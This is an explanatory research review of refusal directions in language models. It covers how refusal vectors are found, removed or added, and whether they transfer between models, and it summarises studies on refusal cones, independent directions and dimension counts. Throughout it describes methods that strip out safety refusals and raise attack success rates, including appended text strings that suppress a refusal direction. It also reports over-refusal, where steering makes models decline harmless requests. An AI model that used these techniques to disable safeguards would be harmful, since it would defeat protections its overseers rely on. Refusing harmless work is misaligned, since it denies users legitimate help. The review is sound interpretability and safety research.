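# Multidimensional refusal and the limits of transferring a single refusal direction between language models

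## Refusal directions and what it means to transfer one

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that affects whether the model declines a request. Adding the vector makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and researchers use refusal directions to study what that training changed inside the model.

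Researchers find each such vector in one particular model. Several groups have since tried to transfer a vector to a second model, with results ranging from near-complete success to no effect. These results bear on an older question about neural networks, called universality, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. The weak form of universality holds that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, and the strong form adds that their internal representations also converge. The survey finds better support for the weak form. A refusal direction that kept its effect in a second model would be some evidence for the strong form.

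### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token. Both read the stream and add their output to it:

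x(next layer) = x + attention output + perceptron output

The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. The model's width is the number of coordinates in the vector, usually several thousand.

A vector of this kind marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has coordinates, and a direction in that space is a vector of length 1. The dot product r̂ᵀx measures how far the activation x extends along the direction r̂. To compare two vectors regardless of length, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

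cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 indicates a real relation.

The idea that a behavior can correspond to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept has a fixed direction in the stream, that the projection onto this direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and that pushing along the direction changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list concepts with curved or scattered representations as counterexamples. Refusal was early and striking evidence for the hypothesis.

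### Finding a refusal direction and testing it

The single-direction account of refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream just after the end of the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other. This is the difference in means:

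r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging removes most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording, and keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. Harmful prompts both concern dangerous subjects and elicit refusals, so r could represent danger and only indirectly the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use "refusal direction" as a description of what the vector does. The calculation gives a different vector at every layer and token position, and they kept the one that performed best on separate validation prompts.

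Two interventions then test the vector. Adding it shifts the activations along r with a strength α:

x′ = x + αr

Removing it subtracts whatever component the activation has along the unit vector r̂ = r/‖r‖:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

In two dimensions, with r̂ = (1, 0), removal sets the first coordinate to zero, so the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer but removed it at every layer so that later components could not write it back into the residual stream.

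The interventions answer different questions. Removal tests whether the direction is necessary: if refusal disappears along with it, the model needed it. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient. A harmless prompt gives the model no reason to refuse, so if it refuses anyway, the vector supplied the reason. (This is a looser sense of "sufficient" than the textbook one, since the rest of the model is still running.)

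A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a model had two directions that could each trigger refusal independently, adding either one would produce refusals, but removing one would leave the other intact, so each would be sufficient but not necessary. If refusal instead required both directions at once, removing either would stop it, but adding only one would not start it.

The validation scores of Arditi and colleagues hint at such a split. They used a quick measure of refusal, the log-odds that the model's first token opens one, so values above zero mean that refusal is more likely than not. On harmful prompts with the direction removed, Llama-3 8B scored −9.7 and Llama-3 70B scored −7.8, which means refusal was very unlikely in both. On harmless prompts with the direction added, the smaller model scored 7.7 and the larger only 0.1. The selection procedure probably contributed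 to the larger model's low score, because it ranked candidate vectors by the effect of removing them and required only that adding them give a score above zero. Still, for the larger model, the evidence that the direction was necessary for refusal was much stronger than the evidence that it was sufficient.

### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The removal test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Removing one direction sharply reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers in every family. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, including a question about the health benefits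 of yoga. They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal in all 13 models.

For most models, removing the direction also changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by no more than the margin of error. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, dropping by one to four points in the largest model of each family. Many of its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

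On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised the share of the 159 standard requests that three Qwen models answered from under 10% to between 78% and 84%. Three Llama-2 models went from almost zero to 23%, 7% and 4%. Those runs included each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Without it, the Llama-2 figures were between 61% and 80%, while Qwen's barely changed. A raw score for a transferred direction therefore means little by itself. A score of 20% would be poor in Qwen 7B but close to the best available in Llama-2 7B with its system prompt. The score should be compared with that of the native direction, meaning a refusal direction estimated in the target model itself.

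### How researchers score refusal

The simplest measure is a refusal score, which counts replies containing stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute, but it counts an incoherent reply without those phrases the same way as a harmful answer. Most studies therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, as scored by a judge model. Studies use different judges. Arditi and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier for the figures above, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used StrongREJECT.

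The choice of evaluator affects how successful an attack appears. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies to an attack that seldom works, and the measured success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human readers found 48 successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and counted 27 other replies as successes, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and added 6. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors overstated success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), however, reports no consistent connection between individual judges' scores and human ratings, and averaging several judges did not help.

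Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise from 8% to 80%, but they might explain a gap of a few points between a transferred direction and a native one. Such a comparison is only worth making if both directions are tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

### Why a vector cannot simply be copied

Suppose a researcher has a good refusal direction for a source model and wants to use it in a target model. The first obstacle is that the models may differ in width. Each token's vector has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3 8B and 8,192 in Llama-3 70B, so a vector from one cannot be added to the residual stream of the other.

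Equal widths would not solve the problem, because the coordinates have no shared meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no privileged axes, so one can rotate the whole space without changing the computation. If we multiply every vector in a model's stream by a rotation matrix Q, and adjust each component to undo the rotation when reading and reapply it when writing, the new model gives the same answer to every prompt, but its refusal direction changes from r to Qr. For a random rotation, r and Qr are almost at right angles, so copying r into the new model would push on something unrelated to refusal. Nothing makes two models trained from different random weights use the same axes, even if they learn the same things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which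 would mean that much of their geometry matches but their coordinates do not.

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found a refusal direction in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Removing it cut the refusal score on JailbreakBench from 97% to 0%. They then applied the same vector to Llama-3 8B, which has the same width, and saw no measurable change. They take this as a sign that the two architectures represent refusal differently. That may be so, but they did not translate the vector into the second model's coordinates, and by the rotation argument, we would expect the same null result even if the two models had identical refusal mechanisms.

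Another difficulty is deciding which layers of the two models to match. Arditi and colleagues found the best refusal direction about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B but more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. Even within the Llama-2 family, its relative depth went from 44% to 65% to 26% as the models grew. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared two ways of matching layers when transferring refusal steering from Llama-3.2 1B to other models. With Llama-3.2 3B as the target, the attack success rate was 89% with a learned pairing of layers and 2% with matching by relative depth. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the target, the learned pairing did worse, at 20% compared with 52%.

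Finally, activations differ in scale between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a steering strength α that suits one would be meaningless in the other.

The usual remedy is an alignment map. Researchers run both models on the same texts, collect the paired activations, and fit a function that predicts the target's activations from the source's. In the common linear case,

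x(target) ≈ M x(source) + b

A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and the product Mr is the transferred direction. Maps range from pure rotations to small neural networks, and none fits perfectly.

It is hard to predict how much steering effect will be lost when a direction is transferred through an imperfect map. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models and obtained 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's native direction. They fitted their maps on neutral text, where the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations. On texts about the two concepts, the maps explained only 13% to 47%. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the maps may be responsible for part of the lost steering effect.

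When a transferred refusal direction works only partly, the transfer may have been inaccurate, or refusal may have further dimensions in the target model. The tests by Arditi and colleagues show that one direction matters a great deal in each model, but not that it is the only one that matters. Wollschläger and colleagues have since found cones of refusal directions inside single models. A transferred vector could therefore match the intended direction in the target and still leave other refusal directions untouched. It is also possible that only one direction matters and that a poor map made the vector miss it. The attack success rate might be the same in both cases.

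## The evidence that refusal has more than one direction

Three groups, each using a different method, have found more than one refusal direction inside a single model. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for new directions by gradient descent. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after extra safety training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. A model could contain several refusal directions and still stop refusing when one is removed, so most of the evidence for how many it needs comes from removal tests.

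### Searching for directions by gradient descent

A researcher who relies on the difference in means will not come across other vectors that do the same job. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the vector is from behaving as a refusal direction should. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The loss has three parts:

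L = λ₁ L(removal) + λ₂ L(addition) + λ₃ L(retention)

The removal part is low when the model, with the vector removed, gives a prepared answer to a harmful prompt. The addition part is low when the model, with the vector added, gives a prepared refusal to a harmless prompt. The retention part compares the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts with and without removal, and penalizes any difference. The weights λ balance the three parts.

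The first two parts were both necessary. In Llama-3 8B, removing a vector trained only to cause refusals when added gave an attack success rate of 20%, compared with more than 80% for vectors trained on both parts.

Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the trained direction worked about as well as removing the difference in means, with attack success rates on JailbreakBench never more than 2.3 points apart. But removing the trained direction reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%, while removing the difference in means lowered it to 52.8%. Some of the damage from removing the difference in means therefore seems to come from components of it that have little to do with refusal.

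Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate their training targets, removing it to produce harmful answers and adding it to produce refusals. They used the same targets for every direction they trained, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Because each direction was trained to reproduce the effects of one existing vector, the search could easily have missed a part of refusal that this vector does not affect.

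### Refusal cones

The next step was to look for whole regions of refusal directions. A refusal cone with N dimensions is the set of non-negative combinations of N basis vectors,

{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

excluding the zero vector. The basis vectors are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. The coefficients cannot be negative because adding −b₁ would work against refusal.

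Every direction in the cone should pass both the addition test and the removal test. To train for this, Wollschläger and colleagues computed the loss on the basis vectors and on random directions between them. After each step, they made the basis vectors perpendicular again. They then drew 256 random directions from each finished cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

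The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, so five is not a sharp limit. In Gemma 2 2B, their performance dropped steeply at five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it dropped faster in small models than in large ones, perhaps because small models have narrower residual streams (1,536 coordinates in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B). The number of dimensions one finds therefore depends on how weak a direction one accepts, and other methods of counting dimensions give different numbers. Adding a direction worked more reliably than removing one. In the Qwen models, almost every sampled direction caused refusals when added, even in the larger cones.

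A cone with several dimensions could still come from a single mechanism. Suppose later layers trigger refusal based on the residual stream's component along one direction, w. Adding any vector with a positive component along w would then push the model toward refusal, and such vectors fill a region with many dimensions.

In a good cone, removing either b₁ or b₂ is enough to stop refusal, which also fits poorly with the idea that separate mechanisms can each produce a refusal alone. The directions in a cone seem more likely to be different ways of interfering with one process, or with processes that depend on each other.

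Refusal directions are not fully interchangeable. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. They compared this with using a single direction and drawing the same number of random replies from the model. With few draws, the cone gave a higher attack success rate, which suggests that different directions work better on different prompts. With many draws, random variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

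### Orthogonal directions are not always independent

The right angles between the basis vectors might suggest that each one acts separately. At a single layer this is true. If r and v are at right angles, so that rᵀv = 0, then removing v leaves the component along r unchanged:

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx

But the next layer reads the entire residual stream and adds its own output to it. If that layer writes r in response to v, removing v early in the model will weaken r in later layers.

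Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. They ran 128 harmful prompts and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations at each layer. Removing either direction reduced the activations' similarity to the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer:

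cos(x, r) = cos(x with v removed, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r removed, v)

Here "x with v removed" means the activation when v is removed from the start of the model's run, so the comparison includes indirect effects through earlier layers. To find such directions, they added a penalty for changes in these cosines. The penalty covered only the first 90% of the layers, because applying it close to the output constrained the model's answers too much. The directions were therefore trained to be independent, and they were approximately so. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference-in-means direction and the first independent direction barely affected each other.

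Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for further directions, each independent of the difference in means and of all the directions before it. Results varied widely between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. Every direction they kept did better than a random vector, but the later ones were weaker. Either the added constraints made the search harder, or the models contain only a few independent directions.

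A search like this can also find vectors that affect the model when a researcher interferes with it but play no part in its ordinary operation. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained strings of text that suppress the first independent direction when a user appends them to a prompt. With these strings, the model answered 36% of the harmful requests, about the same as when they removed the direction. Text in a prompt can therefore suppress this direction, but results from such unusual strings do not show how much it matters for ordinary prompts.

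The best evidence that several directions contribute to refusal comes from removing the independent directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction removed, exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction once four were removed, and then leveled off. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement did not come simply from deleting more of the residual stream.

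Each of those independent directions had also been trained to leave the difference in means undisturbed, so the model probably stopped refusing while the usual refusal direction was still largely present in its activations. If so, the presence of that direction is not enough to make the model refuse. However, the difference in means alone had already given an attack success rate of 78.6% in this model, so that one vector did nearly as much as the four weaker ones together. The joint-removal result also comes from a single model with two billion parameters.

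### Smaller directions tied to particular prompts

Pan and colleagues approached the question through training. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (their abstract calls it Llama 3 8B) and trained it further to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of its answers to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to the activations after it:

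x(after) ≈ W x(before) + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. The difference W − I therefore describes what training changed. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into orthogonal directions and ranks them by size. Pan and colleagues call the largest the dominant direction.

In the later layers, the dominant direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. To interpret it and the smaller ones, they traced each direction back to the words in the prompt that contributed most to it. The dominant direction at layer 14 responded mainly to harmful subjects. Three smaller directions at the same layer responded to features of jailbreaks:

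- One responded to words that set up a hypothetical narrative, such as "imagine" and "fictional". It worked against the dominant direction later in the model and so made refusal less likely.
- Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and it strengthened the dominant direction.
- The last responded when an imaginary scenario came with a request to begin the reply agreeably. It also strengthened the dominant direction.

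The three smaller directions at layer 14 had little influence on the dominant direction at layer 25. By the same relevance measure, they contributed −0.11, 0.09 and 0.09, compared with 0.52 from the dominant direction at layer 14.

Even so, without the small direction for agreeable openings, the model could no longer refuse one family of jailbreaks built on imaginary scenarios, though it still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated refusal altogether. Neither intervention much impaired the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

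Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, leaving in place those most closely related to harmfulness. Refusals fell, and the activations shifted along the dominant direction, so the smaller directions appear to act partly through the dominant one. This differs from Gemma 2 2B, where the directions are independent, and it would explain why removing a single direction can be enough to suppress refusal even when many directions influence it.

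The method finds only what the extra training added. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already refuse plainly harmful requests, and Pan and colleagues point out that features already present before that training may not appear in W − I. The small directions may also reflect the particular jailbreaks in the training data. Pan and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial cues, and found that jailbreaks reworded to avoid those cues still often succeeded after training.

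It is also somewhat unclear what "refusal" means in the removal tests. The tests used a version of the model that, according to the appendix, learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so its refusals may be closer to classifications than to ordinary replies that decline a request.

### Separate directions for different kinds of refusal

Most research on refusal directions uses harmful requests, but chat models may also decline a request because it lacks necessary information, requires an ability they don't have, or treats them as people with bodies and pasts. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 categories of prompts from four datasets. Six concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, and two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last category comes from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and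 harmless ones that resemble them.

For each category, they computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B as the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it varied widely. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 for XSTest and incomplete requests, whose directions were almost at right angles. The safety and policy categories formed one cluster, and the four remaining categories formed another.

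Random variation between samples of prompts cannot explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from other prompts in the same category, the average cosine similarity was 0.97 or higher.

Subject matter is a more serious concern, because a direction computed from prompts about crime might represent crime as well as refusal. The categories share some topics, such as politics and law, which appear in all 11. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts for some categories to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. They then recomputed the directions and added them to Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26. Three of the other five rewrites produced gains of only 4 to 7, and two produced none. Topic does not explain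 everything, but this experiment does not rule out that it contributes substantially.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic more tightly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and nearly the same wording in each set. One prompt asks about something the model cannot know, another asks for something unsafe, and each of these has a harmless counterpart. They tested three models and a further-trained version of each. The cosine similarity between the knowledge-based and safety-based refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two were most similar.

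For the original Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues' figure was 0.71. In the same model, Joad and colleagues found only 0.23 between their general safety direction and the one for requests that treat the model as a person. The comparison is loose because the categories differ and Son and colleagues report the most favorable layer. Still, it suggests differences between the prompts explain part of the distance between the 11 directions.

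### Adding any of the directions has a similar effect

Joad and colleagues next added each direction to the model and measured how often it refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Most of the directions had a similar effect in Llama. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control over how often the model refuses.

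Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since all vectors strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything will look alike. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. Much of that range arises because the safety directions saturate at lower strengths than the others. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths, although the curves have a similar shape.

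The directions differ more in the kind of refusal they produce. With the direction for unsupported requests, every refusal in Gemma cited the model's limits, even though the prompts were harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the prompt as unclear. Most of the safety directions led to refusals on ethical or legal grounds. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals. These figures come from 25 prompts per direction, and another language model judged the responses.

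### The shared core of refusal features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature with its own direction in the residual stream, and a feature is active when it appears in the sum. Joad and colleagues used published autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, for three layers of Gemma 2 9B.

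For every category, Joad and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest difference. All 11 lists shared 591 features at layer 9, 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. (An appendix gives totals of almost 900 for each layer, but these conflict with its own pairwise counts, in which some pairs of categories share fewer than 800.) They interpret the result as a shared core of refusal features, with a longer tail of features for particular subjects and styles. On this account, the 11 directions combine largely the same features in different proportions.

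These features affect refusal. For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten top-ranked features and added the result to Gemma. The model then refused 71% to 100% of the harmful prompts, though over-refusal was nearly as high. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

The size of the core is less certain. A list of 1,000 features is long and may include some that separate unusual prompts from everyday ones without contributing to refusal. The measurements also come from a single token just before the reply. By then the refusal may already be determined, and the categories could look more alike than they did earlier. Joad and colleagues leave earlier tokens to future work.

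The labels for individual features are even less reliable. GPT-4 wrote them after reading the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and they changed with the set of prompts. For example, GPT-4 labeled one feature as detecting requests with missing content when given prompts from the combined data, but as detecting requests for malware and private information when given prompts from the crime data.

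Son and colleagues found a similar arrangement without autoencoders. They trained simple classifiers on the activations to distinguish prompts that call for refusal from harmless counterparts. Classifiers trained on safety prompts were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but those trained on knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, not far above chance. The common part of the safety and knowledge refusal directions made words such as "sorry" more likely. The difference between the directions separated words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy, and it became pronounced only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

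### What removing one direction does

Joad and colleagues got less uniform results from the removal tests than from the addition tests. They pooled harmful and otherwise unsuitable prompts from all 11 categories and measured how many refusals disappeared after they removed a single vector. They tried the 11 category directions and several directions built from other selections of prompts.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
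|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11 directions) | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.8% | 0.9–91.8% |
| Equal numbers from every category (average of five samples) | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Several categories, clear-cut refusals only (average of five samples) | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |
| Several categories, clear-cut refusals only (best of five samples) | 81.1% | 69.5% | 63.4% |
| A selection from the WildGuardMix dataset alone | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

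In their main text, Joad and colleagues describe a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories, which eliminated 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. According to the appendix, however, the Gemma and Llama figures come from the best of five samples of clear-cut refusals, and the Qwen figure comes from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset. Directions built from equal numbers of prompts per category eliminated far fewer refusals on average, and the results varied widely between samples, from 17% to 64% in Qwen.

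Mixing the categories therefore cannot fully explain why some directions work. In Gemma, the category direction from WildGuardMix eliminated 1.8% of refusals, while the direction from the other selection in the same dataset eliminated 75.8%. All of the more successful directions also used the same set of harmless prompts, and that choice may matter as much as the choice of refused prompts. A category direction can also work on its own. In Qwen, the XSTest direction eliminated 91.8% of refusals, more than any of the mixtures.

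The Llama results also warrant caution because the test used prompts that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention.

The main text also states that removing "the safety-derived direction" makes safety refusals collapse. This statement rests on a separate test, in which Gemma's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% in the safety and policy categories but stayed between 34% and 45% in the other four. It seems to contradict the table, where no category direction eliminated more than 18% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals. In the pooled test, however, the direction from the WildGuardMix selection had roughly the same effect as in the separate test, eliminating 95.7% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals and 25.0% of the others. The two results are compatible if the "safety-derived" vector came from a similar selection.

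Wollschläger and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B and found that removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 79.1% on JailbreakBench. One vector can evidently disable most safety refusals in this model, and the category directions were poor choices for that purpose.

Simple geometry may explain why adding these directions induces refusal so effectively while removing them does so little to stop it. Suppose again that refusal depends on a single direction w, and that a category direction r has cosine similarity c with it. Adding r with strength α moves the activation along w by αc, so a researcher can make up for a small c by increasing α. Removing r has no adjustable strength. If the activation lies along w, removing r leaves a fraction 1 − c² of its component along w. With c = 0.5, a typical similarity between categories, 75% of that component remains.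 So even if the model relied on only one direction, adding any of eleven distinct directions could trigger refusal, and removing most of them could fail to stop it.

This cannot fully explain the results for Gemma. Even the best direction built from several categories, which eliminated 96.9% of the safety and policy refusals, eliminated only 40.6% of the rest. In that model, refusals that concern missing information or the model's limits appear to depend on something more. But every direction in the pooled test is a single vector, however mixed its prompts, so the results leave open whether a better single vector exists or whether several have to be removed. Settling this would require removing several category directions together and comparing the result with the best single vector on the same prompts. The joint removal in Gemma 2 2B comes closest to this, but it covered only harmful requests.

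## How many dimensions refusal has, and why models differ

Removing one refusal direction disables most refusals in some models and almost none in others. These models may have different numbers of refusal directions, although the number depends on the counting method. If the numbers differ, the refusal directions of a source model and a target model may not match, no matter how accurately a researcher maps vectors between the models.

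### Counting by variance

One way to count the dimensions of refusal starts with a matrix that has one row per harmful prompt. Each row is the model's activation just before its reply, minus the average activation on harmless prompts, so the average of the rows is the difference in means. If every row pointed the same way, one dimension would describe them all. In practice the rows point in different directions, and there are several ways to summarize that spread.

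Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher picks a threshold, such as 80% of the total variance, and counts the directions needed to reach it.

Stable rank, which Labunets (2026) uses in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, needs no threshold:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

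The σs are the singular values of the matrix M, in descending order. Their squares measure how much of M lies along each of its main directions. The stable rank is 1 if all of M lies along one direction, and k if M is spread equally across k directions.

The two measures can give very different values. If the largest squared singular value is 50 and fifty others are each 1, the total is 100. The stable rank is then 100/50 = 2, but reaching 80% of the total takes 31 components. The component count is higher because it is sensitive to the many small values, whereas stable rank mainly reflects how far the largest direction dominates.

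Subtracting the average row first also changes the result. Principal component analysis normally does this, which removes the difference in means. Labunets computes stable rank without this step, so a long difference-in-means vector pulls the result toward 1. For example, if that vector has a squared length of 9 and the prompts vary around it with a variance of 1 in each of three directions perpendicular to it and to each other, the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.3, without the subtraction and 3 with it. In OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a small open model, Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 harmful prompts.

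### Variation and control

None of these measures tests what the model does. Prompts differ in topic, wording and task, and the activations reflect all of these differences, so a direction can account for much of the variance without affecting refusal. Labunets similarly notes that a layer can have a high stable rank even though its refusal direction barely influences behavior.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, name the two properties. Refusal is causally linear if removing one direction changes behavior substantially, and representationally linear if one direction summarizes the activations well. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests with its over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless tasks such as translating a sentence with alarming content. Removing the direction for harmful-request refusals reduced those refusals from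 65% to 20%, and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Over-refusals also needed more principal components than harmful-request refusals to explain 80% of the variance.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal occupies a subspace with more dimensions. The component count is weak evidence for this, because the 48 over-refusals came from two different tasks, and the activations in the middle layers clustered mainly by task. Some of the extra components probably represent translation or sentiment analysis. A behavioral test supports the conclusion better. Steering separately for each task eliminated the over-refusals, and harmful refusals fell to 30%, a smaller drop than under the single direction.

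For transfer, the useful count is the number of directions a researcher must remove before the model stops refusing. This count can be misleading too, because it depends on how well the researcher estimates each direction. Suppose refusal depends on one direction, w = (1, 0), and a researcher has two poor estimates of it, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Removing either one leaves half of the activation's component along w, while removing both eliminates it. The researcher would count two directions although refusal depends on only one.

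### Prototypes from self-organizing maps

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that a single average describes harmful activations poorly. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of points called prototypes that spread out to cover the data. At each step, the algorithm picks an activation x, finds the nearest prototype, and moves that prototype and its neighbors on the grid toward x:

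w ← w + αθ(x − w)

Here w is a prototype, α is the step size, and θ is largest for the nearest prototype and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. Subtracting the harmless average from a finished prototype gives a candidate refusal direction.

Piras and colleagues prove that a map with one prototype reduces to the difference in means. A lone prototype is always the nearest, so θ can be set to 1, and the update for prototype w and activation x becomes w ← w + α(x − w). This is gradient descent, one example at a time, on the average squared distance between w and the activations, which is smallest only at their mean μ. On average, each step multiplies the gap between w and μ by 1 − α, though random sampling leaves some jitter that depends on α. If α = 1/t at step t and the algorithm visits each activation once, w is a running average and ends exactly at μ. Subtracting the average harmless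 activation from μ gives the usual refusal direction.

The researchers chose to use 16 prototypes, so that number is not an estimate of how many dimensions refusal has. To see how many directions mattered, they searched for the sets of two to seven directions whose removal worked best on validation prompts, then tested those sets on the 159 standard HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "trained direction" is a single vector found with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

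| Model | No removal | Difference in means | Trained direction | Two prototype directions | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 15 | 32 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen 7B | 43 | 81 | 83 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen 14B | 46 | 75 | 46 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 78 | 76 | 89 | 96 |
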